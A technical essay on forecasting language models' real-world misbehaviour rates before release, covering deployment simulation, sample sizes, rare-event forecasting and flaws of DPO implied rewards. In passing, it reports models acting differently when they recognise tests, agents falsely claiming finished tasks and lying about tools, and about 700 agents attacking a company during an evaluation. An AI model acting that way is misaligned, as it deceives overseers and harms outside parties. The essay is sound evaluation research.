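A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and real prefixes make recognition harder. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of traditional tests. Oversight or grading came up in GPT-5.2's private reasoning in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones.

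A newer model has weakened this advantage, at least for agents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several models produced those records, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the simulation.

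Astra had 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed awareness, Astra had 57% fewer. So awareness that the models put into words doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result, but this check can't detect awareness that a model keeps out of its written reasoning.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between volunteers and older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last response in 100,000 of them. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick which of two models would have the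 lower rate of a given misbehaviour gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real-world rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. This is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but often too imprecise to show whether a new model is better than the last.

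The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, so a prefix can elicit a misbehaviour from a new model without containing it.

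Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for forecasts of concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. That makes sense, because a grader needs evidence of what the model believed to decide whether the model hid a doubt.

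### How many samples a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour's true rate is p, the probability that n sampled responses contain no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample size needed for a 95% upper bound of p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in 100,000 responses, the evaluator needs to sample 299,572 responses with none flagged. A single flagged response raises the number needed by more than half.

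| Rate to rule out | Responses needed if none are flagged | Responses needed if one is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |

These numbers hold only if the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the evaluator needs twice as many responses. Measuring a rate also takes many more samples than ruling one out. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses, estimating the rate with a standard error of 20% of its value requires about 25 cases, and so about 2.5 million responses.

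OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the limit of these experiments as one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would have a 37% chance of containing no cases. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would not appear in about 90% of simulations of a million conversations, but would occur about 100 times in a billion real ones.

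Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for this by reweighting, as off-policy estimators do. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 responses, and only in the 1% of conversations that discuss weapons. Its rate within that group is one in 1,000, so 3,000 clean responses from the group would provide as much evidence as 300,000 from all conversations. The method requires knowing where the failures occur, and the evaluator may not know this for a new kind of failure.

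### Forecasting failures that the sample doesn't contain

A prompt can be dangerous even if the one response an evaluator sampled was harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this hidden risk to predict failures that haven't occurred yet. It defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's response shows a given behaviour. An evaluator can estimate this by sampling many responses to the prompt. If the behaviour is producing one exact harmful wording, the evaluator can instead calculate the probability from the model's token probabilities.

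Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest probability to expect among n prompts. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ c · n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants. The researchers estimate both constants from the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then calculate Q for a much larger number of prompts.

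Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. With this tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the base-10 logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% among 100,000. An evaluator who sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

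Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous substances. For each one, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. They used a small set of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set, then compared the forecast with the actual highest value. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

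Over a wider range of tests, with 100 to 1,000 prompts in the small set and 10,000 to 90,000 in the large one, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The average absolute error was still below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were very small. The method also did better than fitting a normal distribution to all the prompts' scores. That alternative had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method.

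Those tests used the probability of one exact harmful sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 prompts, the researchers sampled complete responses and checked them for a key ingredient. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of drawing out the harmful response, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 prompts.

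The method forecasts behavior on more prompts of the same kind, and the researchers did not test what happens when the kind of prompt changes. This gap is serious for misuse because attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. The forecasts also depend on only ten data points, so they can vary a lot between small tests. An evaluator could apply the method to prefixes from real conversations, but would have to sample many responses to each prefix instead of one.

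### What defenders of offline estimates can reply

The argument for sampling is strongest for a chatbot that only writes text. An agent also edits files, searches the web and sends requests, and what it does next depends on the results. To sample an agent, the evaluator has to simulate those results.

Williams and colleagues use another language model to write them. They give it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some network services. They tested this setup on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff by asking a judge model to pick the real continuation from a real and a simulated one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the writing model had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that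 the judge couldn't tell them apart. The rate was lower for later models, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

This is good evidence that the simulated results look plausible, but plausible results can still be wrong. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the original record helps less when the new agent takes a different path from the old one. This is another form of the coverage problem, because the evaluator no longer has to infer the candidate's actions from old data but has to infer how the world would have responded to them. There is some evidence that the forecasts are useful anyway. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and internal monitoring found an increase of similar size.

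Deployment simulation also stops after one response. A candidate that flatters a user slightly in each message may do most of its harm later, in a conversation that no stored prefix contains. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. Their error analysis supports this finding. GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier turns in the older prefixes and GPT-5.4 wrote those in its own, so the prefix error, which never exceeded a factor of about 2.5, includes any effect of this difference.

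That is reassuring for average ChatGPT conversations, but less so for unusually long ones, which have little influence on an average. OpenAI runs separate tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which a simulated user reacts to each response over a long conversation. These tests can reveal problems that develop slowly, but because they are deliberately adversarial, they can't measure how often those problems occur. Offline estimates have the same difficulty with long conversations.

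The most serious objection to sampling is that running an agent can do harm. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside evaluators. Simulated tools reduce this danger but make the test less realistic. Scoring old records avoids it completely, because the candidate never acts. But if no earlier agent attempted such an attack, the records can't be used to estimate how likely the candidate is to attempt one.

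## Whether an implied value says anything absolute about safety

Preference data are relative because they show which response to a prompt people liked better, not whether either was acceptable. A deployment rate is absolute, so an evaluator who scores stored text with the implied reward has to work out what a score of, for example, 0.30 means for safety.

### A constant that no comparison reveals

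Suppose a second user has already breathed in the toxic gas and asks what to do. This time all three possible responses are bad. The best tells the user to rest but not to leave the room, another is a refusal, and the worst tells the user to carry on cleaning. The reference model assigns them the same probabilities as before (0.60, 0.39 and 0.01), and every true reward is 5 lower than before.

| Response | True reward, first prompt | True reward, second prompt | Ideal tuned probability, both prompts | Implied reward, both prompts |
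|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | −4 | 0.807 | 0.30 |
| Refusal | 0 | −5 | 0.193 | −0.70 |
| Worst | −3 | −8 | 0.0002 | −3.70 |

The gaps between the rewards are the same on both prompts, so in both cases people prefer the best response to the refusal 73% of the time and to the worst response 98% of the time. Ideal tuning then produces the same probabilities and implied rewards on both prompts, but the true expected reward is 0.81 on the first and −4.19 on the second.

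Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and the same ideal tuned model. More comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't determine that amount, and even a Bayesian method, which spreads probability over all the rewards that fit, would get no information about it from the data.

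DPO chooses among the equivalent rewards by convention. Its implied reward is the one for which exp(reward / β), averaged over the reference model's responses, equals 1. The implied rewards for a prompt therefore can't all be negative. Even if every response to the second prompt is bad, at least one must score zero or higher.

An explicit reward model doesn't have this restriction, but its zero point is also arbitrary, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Nothing in the training checks whether the network learns sensible levels, though it may do so because it uses the same features for every prompt. For example, if dangerous advice lowers the score on prompts where labellers could compare it with safe advice, it may also lower the score where every response is dangerous. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores are comparable only between items or features connected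 by similar training comparisons. If labellers never compare responses across two domains, the data provide no basis for comparing scores across them.

### The same problem at every token

Even more is undetermined for single tokens. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that the following change to a reward never changes which policy is best:

new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

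The *potential* Φ can be any function of the situation, and the change is called *potential-based shaping*. It has no effect on the best policy because whatever an agent gains by entering a situation, it pays back on leaving. Apart from rescaling the rewards, this is the only kind of change that is safe without further assumptions about the decision process. (Rescaling creates a problem of its own for outsiders. Doubling β and every reward gives the same tuned model, so someone who has both models but doesn't know β can't tell how large a unit of reward is.)

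In the cleaners example, let Φ be −10 after the word "Sure" and zero everywhere else. This subtracts 10 from the reward for writing "Sure" and adds 10 to the reward for the next step. Every finished response has the same total reward as before, so people's choices and the tuned model stay the same. But the value after "Sure" rises from 0.98 to 10.98, because it includes the 10 added at the next step.

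In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues link the potential to a free choice in the network's logits. Adding 10 to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged but, with β = 1, raises the value calculated from them by 10. An evaluator therefore shouldn't read a value directly from the logits.

The running total of log-ratios is safer to use because it depends only on probabilities. It is 0.28 after "Sure" under either reward. But it equals the change in value only if all the reward comes at the end. Under the shaped reward, the same 0.28 is the sum of an immediate reward of −10 and a rise in value of 10.28. Evaluators who use the running total to look for where the value dropped in a transcript are therefore assuming that all the reward comes at the end.

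The prompt constant is a special case of shaping. For example, a potential of 5 at the prompt and zero elsewhere lowers every response's total by 5.

### Why a model's average score for itself is never negative

Suppose the evaluator instead has the candidate model write new responses and averages their implied rewards. By the definition of KL divergence, the average for a prompt is

Σ_y π(y | x) · β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

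KL divergence is never negative, so the average can't be negative for any model. The next table gives the average for four models on the first prompt.

| Model | How often it gives the harmful recipe | Average implied reward on its own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0 |
| Ideal tuned model | 0.02% | 0.10 |
| Model tuned on data without the recipe | 10% | 0.23 |
| Model that always gives the recipe | 100% | 4.61 |

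The third model, from the discussion of absent data, scores more than twice as high as the ideal model. The model that always gives the recipe gets the highest possible score with this reference model. The average measures how far tuning has moved the model, regardless of direction.

The true expected reward of an ideally tuned model is this average plus β log Z, the prompt constant. It is 0.102 + 0.704 = 0.806 on the first prompt and 0.102 − 4.296 = −4.194 on the second. These rewards differ only because of β log Z, which the implied reward leaves out.

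### People don't choose only for safety

Even if the evaluator knew every constant, the implied value would measure how much people like the responses. People care about helpfulness and style as well as safety, so even a perfect estimate of their preferences may not give a rate of harm.

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the medical responses that clinicians preferred were also safer. Clinicians compared pairs of responses without knowing which models had written them. They also scored each response from −2 to 2 on criteria such as harmlessness, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure. In about 5,200 comparisons with both kinds of judgement, the preferred response was less harmless than the other in 4.0% of cases and no better in 46.0%.

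The second figure includes the first, so the two responses tied in 42% of cases and the preferred one was safer in 54%. When the scores differed, clinicians preferred the safer response 93% of the time. This is a closer link than the paper's title suggests, although the same clinician made both judgements and may have scored the preferred response higher on every measure because they liked it. The ties are a bigger problem for an evaluator, because both responses could have been harmless or both harmful, and the preference doesn't show which.

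Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features best account for the choices. Length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588, slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness at 0.551, on a measure where guessing scores 0. All the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups overlap a great deal. The paper treats completeness as a surface feature, which is debatable because an incomplete medical answer can be dangerous.

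The two models that clinicians liked best, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar preference scores. But 18.0% of the harmlessness ratings for GPT-OSS 120B were failures, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Clinicians didn't test every model on the same cases, which may explain part of this gap.

Ordinary users' choices may be less closely related to safety. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found that general arena votes do little to encourage less harmful responses. In a model tuned on such votes, a drop in implied value could mark the start of a refusal.

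*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) works out when a reward learned from many people's preferences would at least rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. It splits each person's reward into an individual reward for their own goals and a shared penalty for unsafe actions. With unlimited data, the learned reward ranks every safe sequence of actions above every unsafe one if the penalty exceeds 2L times the largest individual reward for one action, where L is the number of actions in a sequence. For a single action and individual rewards between −1 and 1, that threshold is 2. People who vote for toxic content over a refusal evidently don't apply a penalty that large.

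Even when the condition holds, the learned value mixes safety with other goals. In simulated control tasks, Lin and Brown let one group supply ten times as much data as the others. The reward model scored safe behaviour above unsafe, but it also inflated the scores of behaviour that served that group's goal. An evaluator would still need labels to find the score that separates safe from unsafe behaviour.

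### Comparing without the constant

An evaluator can avoid the missing constant by comparing only responses to the same prompt. This is sound and helps find the worst of several stored responses. On the second prompt, it correctly ranks the refusal below the advice to rest, but it doesn't show that both are harmful. Within-prompt comparisons also aren't enough to calculate a deployment rate, which combines responses to many prompts.

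Another option is to score the same stored response with two tuned models that share a reference model and β. The reference probabilities cancel, and the difference between the implied rewards is

β log [π₁(y | x) / π₂(y | x)]

For the harmful recipe, the model tuned on incomplete data scores 2.30 and the ideal model scores −3.70. The difference of 6.0 means the first model gives the recipe about 400 times as often. That is a real warning, but an evaluator could get it from the ratio of the two models' probabilities without any theory of rewards. The evaluator also had to know already that the recipe was harmful. Importance weighting uses such ratios to estimate one model's rate of harm from the other's.

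### What an anchor restores and what it costs

Another kind of data can supply the information that comparisons lack. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains in general how combining data sources reduces the ambiguity of a reward. Here, knowing the value of one response to each prompt is enough to remove the ambiguity.

Suppose someone labels the refusal on the second prompt with its true reward, −5. Its implied reward is −0.70, so the constant is −4.30. Adding −4.30 to the other implied rewards gives −4 for the best response and −8 for the worst, both of which are correct. Adding it to the average implied reward of the model's own responses gives the true expected reward, −4.19. Any error in the label shifts every reward for that prompt by the same amount.

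The anchor needs a known value on the reward scale, which most existing baselines lack. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that measured rewards relative to a human-written response. A score of zero then means the response is as good as the human's, which is reassuring only if the human's response was safe. *RRC* (2026) scores each response by how many of a few fixed anchor responses it beats, which takes 64 comparisons for 16 responses and four anchors. This score is still relative unless someone knows how good the anchors are.

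Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, get an anchor with little extra effort by letting labellers reject every response. Suppose rejection has a true reward of −2 on both prompts, and labellers see the best response and the refusal. They would reject both 3.5% of the time on the first prompt and 84% of the time on the second, but those who picked a response would split the same way on both prompts. The best response's reward relative to rejection is 3 on the first prompt and −2 on the second, so its sign shows whether the response is acceptable.

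Rho and Lee let the value of rejection vary between prompts, since people tolerate more errors in creative writing than in factual answers. A positive score therefore means "good enough for this prompt", and two responses with equal scores may differ in how much harm they do. The zero point also depends on keeping all the records. If a developer discards half of the rejections to balance the data, every reward rises by log 2, or about 0.69. HelpSteer2-Preference, a public data set, let labellers mark pairs in which neither response was valid, but excluded those pairs.

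The only experiment used movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. Even with the anchor, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable responses on 1,000 prompts. When it picked the highest-scoring of 32 responses to each prompt, the number rose to 210, because high-scoring responses are more likely to be overrated. Using a stricter threshold and stopping the search once a response passed it reduced the number to 63.

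Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two coarse labels to a response, showing whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Their model estimates both the average quality people perceive in a response and how much their opinions vary. Preferences alone don't determine the level or scale of these estimates, but adding two thresholds does. If 84% of judgements put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, a normal distribution must have a mean and standard deviation of 1.

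Halving the number of these labels hardly reduced accuracy on a standard benchmark. But the benchmark tests which of two responses the model prefers, so it can't show whether the absolute level is right. The labels also came from language model judges or another reward model, with thresholds set relative to the average score. If that reward model learned from preferences, its own level is arbitrary too.

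Labellers could also compare responses to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends for explicit reward models. In the example, people would prefer the toxic gas recipe on the first prompt (−3) to the best response on the second (−4) 73% of the time. That rate corresponds to a reward gap of 1, but the implied rewards differ by −4, so the two prompt constants must differ by 5.

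Measuring that gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20 comparisons. If labellers instead compared the best responses to the two prompts, which are 5 apart, they would agree 99.3% of the time, and the same precision would take about 600 comparisons. The paper recommends comparisons across prompts partly because the gaps tend to be larger, which makes the labels more reliable. But when a gap is large enough to make the winner obvious, its size is hard to measure. Comparisons across prompts also measure only how the prompts differ, so at least one prompt still needs an absolute anchor.

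Anchoring may save few labels. Suppose half of all prompts are like the first and half like the second, and the evaluator wants the average true reward. Labelling one of the tuned model's own responses to each sampled prompt gives a variance of 6.41 per label, with 6.25 from differences between prompts and 0.16 from differences between responses to the same prompt. Anchors combined with perfect implied rewards remove only the 0.16, so they reduce the number of labels needed by about 2.5%. The reduction would be larger if the prompts had similar constants, but finding that out also takes labels. Labels on the tuned model's own responses can also record whether each response is harmful, which gives a rate of harmful responses that doesn't depend on the implied reward.

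## Whether the preference data cover what the model will do

An anchor fixes the level of the rewards for a prompt only if the differences between those rewards are right. The preference data determine the difference between two responses' rewards only if labellers compared the responses directly or a chain of comparisons connects them.

Suppose again that the data on the household cleaners question compare only the helpful answer with the refusal. All three models below give the helpful answer about 4.2 times as often as the refusal, so they have exactly the same DPO loss.

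| Model | Helpful | Refusal | Harmful recipe | Average implied reward on its own responses | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.807 | 0.193 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Recipe at 10% | 0.726 | 0.174 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Recipe at 90% | 0.081 | 0.019 | 0.90 | 3.83 | −2.62 |

The worst model has by far the highest average implied reward, because that average equals β times its KL divergence from the reference model.

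Gaps like this arise easily in preference data. The reference model gives the recipe 1% of the time, so if the developer samples only two of its responses to this prompt, there is a 98% chance that neither gives the recipe.

### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues worked out how much coverage a tuning method needs in order to end up near the best policy. Their stronger condition is *global coverage*:

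π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C, for every policy π, prompt x and response y

The weaker one is *local KL-ball coverage*, which limits the ratio only for policies near the reference model:

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_ε, for every π whose average KL(π ‖ π_ref) is at most ε

DPO provably needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for methods that sample online. These methods follow the classic recipe with an explicit reward model. They are online only in the sense that they sample from the language model during tuning, and they collect no new human judgements.

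In the proof, each tuned model is optimal for its own learned reward, so it can fall short of the best policy only where the learned and true rewards disagree. Training limits this disagreement to a mean squared error of e on the reference model's responses. If the tuned model gives some responses up to C times as often as the reference model does, errors on those responses count up to C times as much, so the shortfall is at most of the order of C√e.

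For online methods, the smaller constant C_ε replaces C. If all reward scores lie between −R and R, a model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty will have a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference model, because beyond that the reference model itself would score higher on the same objective. DPO has no such limit, because its loss compares the tuned model with the reference model only on stored responses and does not penalise moving probability to other responses.

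Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail without global coverage, using an example with three responses, one of which has zero probability under the reference model. They construct a policy whose implied rewards for the other two are slightly too low. The leftover probability goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so in practice the coverage constant C is finite but very large.

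The theorem shows that some policies that fit the data well are bad, but it does not show that training would find one. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise this objection in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They also show that DPO can fail even with good coverage if the model is too simple to represent the true reward.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third, so C is only 3. The tuned model has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. People usually prefer the first, so training raises θ, which lowers the probability of the second response, the one with the highest reward. If β is 1 and the data contain no other comparisons, that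 probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.85.

This is consistent with Song and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes that the implied reward is accurate on the reference model's responses. The single-number model can't meet that assumption. Real networks have billions of parameters, but there are far more possible responses, so an evaluator can't take for granted that these networks meet it.

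Online methods can still be unsafe, even though their guarantee needs less coverage. Suppose the explicit reward model was trained without the recipe and wrongly scores it 3, but correctly scores the helpful answer 1 and the refusal 0. The tuned model would then give the recipe 9% of the time, which is much better than 90% but still too often for any developer to release it.

Song and colleagues also propose a compromise, *hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty calculated on the model's own samples. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%.

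In the cleaners example, the added penalty would rule out the 90% model. If the ratio between the helpful answer and the refusal stays at 4.2, the penalty is smallest when the model gives the recipe 1.1% of the time, which is close to the reference model's 1% but about 45 times the ideal rate. The penalty can stop an unseen response from becoming much more common, but it carries no information about whether the response is harmful.

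The KL figures also show how poor coverage is in practice. A KL divergence of 69 means that the logarithm of the ratio averages 69 over the tuned model's responses, which corresponds to a ratio of about 10³⁰, even though the summaries were at most 53 tokens long. Even HyPO's 49 corresponds to about 10²¹.

### Why a small KL divergence can hide a large ratio

Most developers who track how far training has moved a model look at the average KL divergence. A low value suggests that typical responses have changed little, but the probability of a rare response can still have changed greatly, because the average uses the logarithm of each probability ratio and gives rare responses little weight.

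Suppose the reference model gives some harmful response once in a billion times and the tuned model gives it once in a thousand. The ratio is a million, but the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the tuned model's responses. The logarithm of a million is only 13.8, and this response has a weight of only a thousandth in the average. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is 0.013, about an eighth of the ideal tuned model's 0.10. Song and colleagues note that for a given KL divergence ε, the ratio for a response can be as large as exp(ε / π(y | x)), which grows very rapidly as the response gets rarer.

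Averaging over prompts hides even more. If a model behaves like the 90% model on one prompt in 1,000 and like the ideal model on the rest, its average KL divergence rises only from 0.102 to 0.106.

The average of the ratio without the logarithm is much more sensitive. It equals 1 for an unchanged model and about 1,001 for the model with the once-in-a-thousand response. This average is one plus the Pearson χ² divergence, which sets the penalty in conservative Q-learning.

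### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this sensitivity to repair DPO. Their method, χPO, changes one line of the loss. Where DPO has the logarithm of the probability ratio z, χPO has

φ(z) = z + log z

It also clips the difference between the two responses' scores. For small ratios, φ behaves like the logarithm, but for large ones it grows in proportion to the ratio. Making a response many times more common therefore requires a much higher implied reward. Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of about exp(R/β), where R is now the range of the rewards. With χPO, the limit is about 1 + R/β. If R is 4 and β is 0.1, the limits are about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 41.

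The guarantee is that for any policy π* one might compare with, the tuned model's true expected reward falls short of π*'s by at most a constant multiple of

V · exp(2R) · √[C(π*) · log(N/δ) / n]

with probability 1 − δ. Here n is the number of preference pairs, N the number of models under consideration, V the largest allowed difference between two implied rewards, and C(π*) the average ratio for π*. The data therefore only have to cover one good policy, and not every policy that training might produce. DPO's known guarantees require the latter.

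Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reference model trained on n preference pairs. It gives a decent response half the time and two others, one excellent and one bad, with probability 1/(2n) each. There is about a 14% chance that neither of these two appears in the data, so the data don't show which is better and the learned reward may favor the bad one. With 1,000 pairs and β at about 0.07, DPO would then give the bad response about half the time, while χPO would give it at most about 1.4% of the time.

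The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the pairs come from the reference model, and that the class of models contains the ideal policy. The best β depends on C(π*), which the developer doesn't know. The limit V on implied rewards is also essential, because the new loss still contains no term for a response missing from the data.

In the cleaners example, suppose β is 1 and implied rewards can differ by at most 8, which is twice the range of the true rewards. Under DPO's formula, a model can fit the comparisons between the helpful answer and the refusal perfectly and still give the recipe 94% of the time. Under χPO's formula, it can give the recipe at most 6.4% of the time, which is still six times the reference model's rate. The guarantee covers expected reward, which a harmful response may barely affect if it is rare enough.

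In a summarisation experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO had similar win rates at standard settings, 56.5% and 55.8%. After four passes through the data instead of one, the win rates were 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. With a tenth of the usual β, DPO's win rate fell to 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed above 50%. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the experiment didn't measure safety.

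### Where the probability goes

The bad policies in these proofs are worst cases, but real training also moves probability to responses outside the data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 earlier works that describe DPO lowering the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses together. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must become more likely.

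The probability of the preferred responses can fall even while the loss is improving, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. This happened because the network represents each word as a vector, and training pushes the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Whatever the two words share, presumably including the negation, mostly cancels out. Words whose vectors align with what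 remains gain probability, whatever they mean.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make two models refuse unsafe prompts more often. Both models had already had some safety training, and the preference pairs consisted of two responses sampled from the model itself. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training taught the models to prefer one refusal to the other, but it made both refusals less likely and shifted that probability to responses that complied.

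This result is close to the 90% model in the cleaners example, and it happened even though the pairs came from the model itself, as the theory assumes. Two samples per prompt are too few to cover what a model might say. An evaluator who checked the implied rewards on the stored pairs could find that the model had learned the recorded preferences without seeing that it now refused less than half as often as before.

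Razin and colleagues can predict which pairs cause the problem. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Their score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented it, though refusals rose less. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses avoided the problem too. Displacement is therefore a risk of certain pairs rather than an inevitable result of DPO.

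Song and colleagues show that when the best response is missing from the data, a model may generalise correctly by making that response more likely and both responses in the data less likely. But we can't tell from the data alone whether an unseen response that becomes more likely is the best one or a dangerous one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss does not explicitly reward good responses that are absent from the comparisons. For the same reason, it does not explicitly penalise harmful responses that are absent.

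Later work has examined which responses become more likely during tuning. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a training step on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, and hardly affected unrelated ones. When the training data contained many pairs, training on one pair also affected related responses in others. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that probability can shift to responses that were already likely before tuning, even if nobody preferred them. An evaluator might therefore first check which responses the reference model already tends to give.

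A model that ranks responses correctly does not always generate good ones. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving, using a loss based on the average log-probability per token. On 600 new lists, the model put the right response first 99.5% of the time. But 89% of the probability that training took from other tokens went to a single token, "textt", which the original model almost never used, and nearly every sampled response repeated it. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way.

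The cause was a shift in the network's internal state that was nearly the same for preferred and rejected responses. In the collapsing models the researchers examined, this shift lowered the average log-probability of both by between 15 and 65 per token, but changed the difference between them by less than 3. A loss that depends only on differences therefore changes very little.

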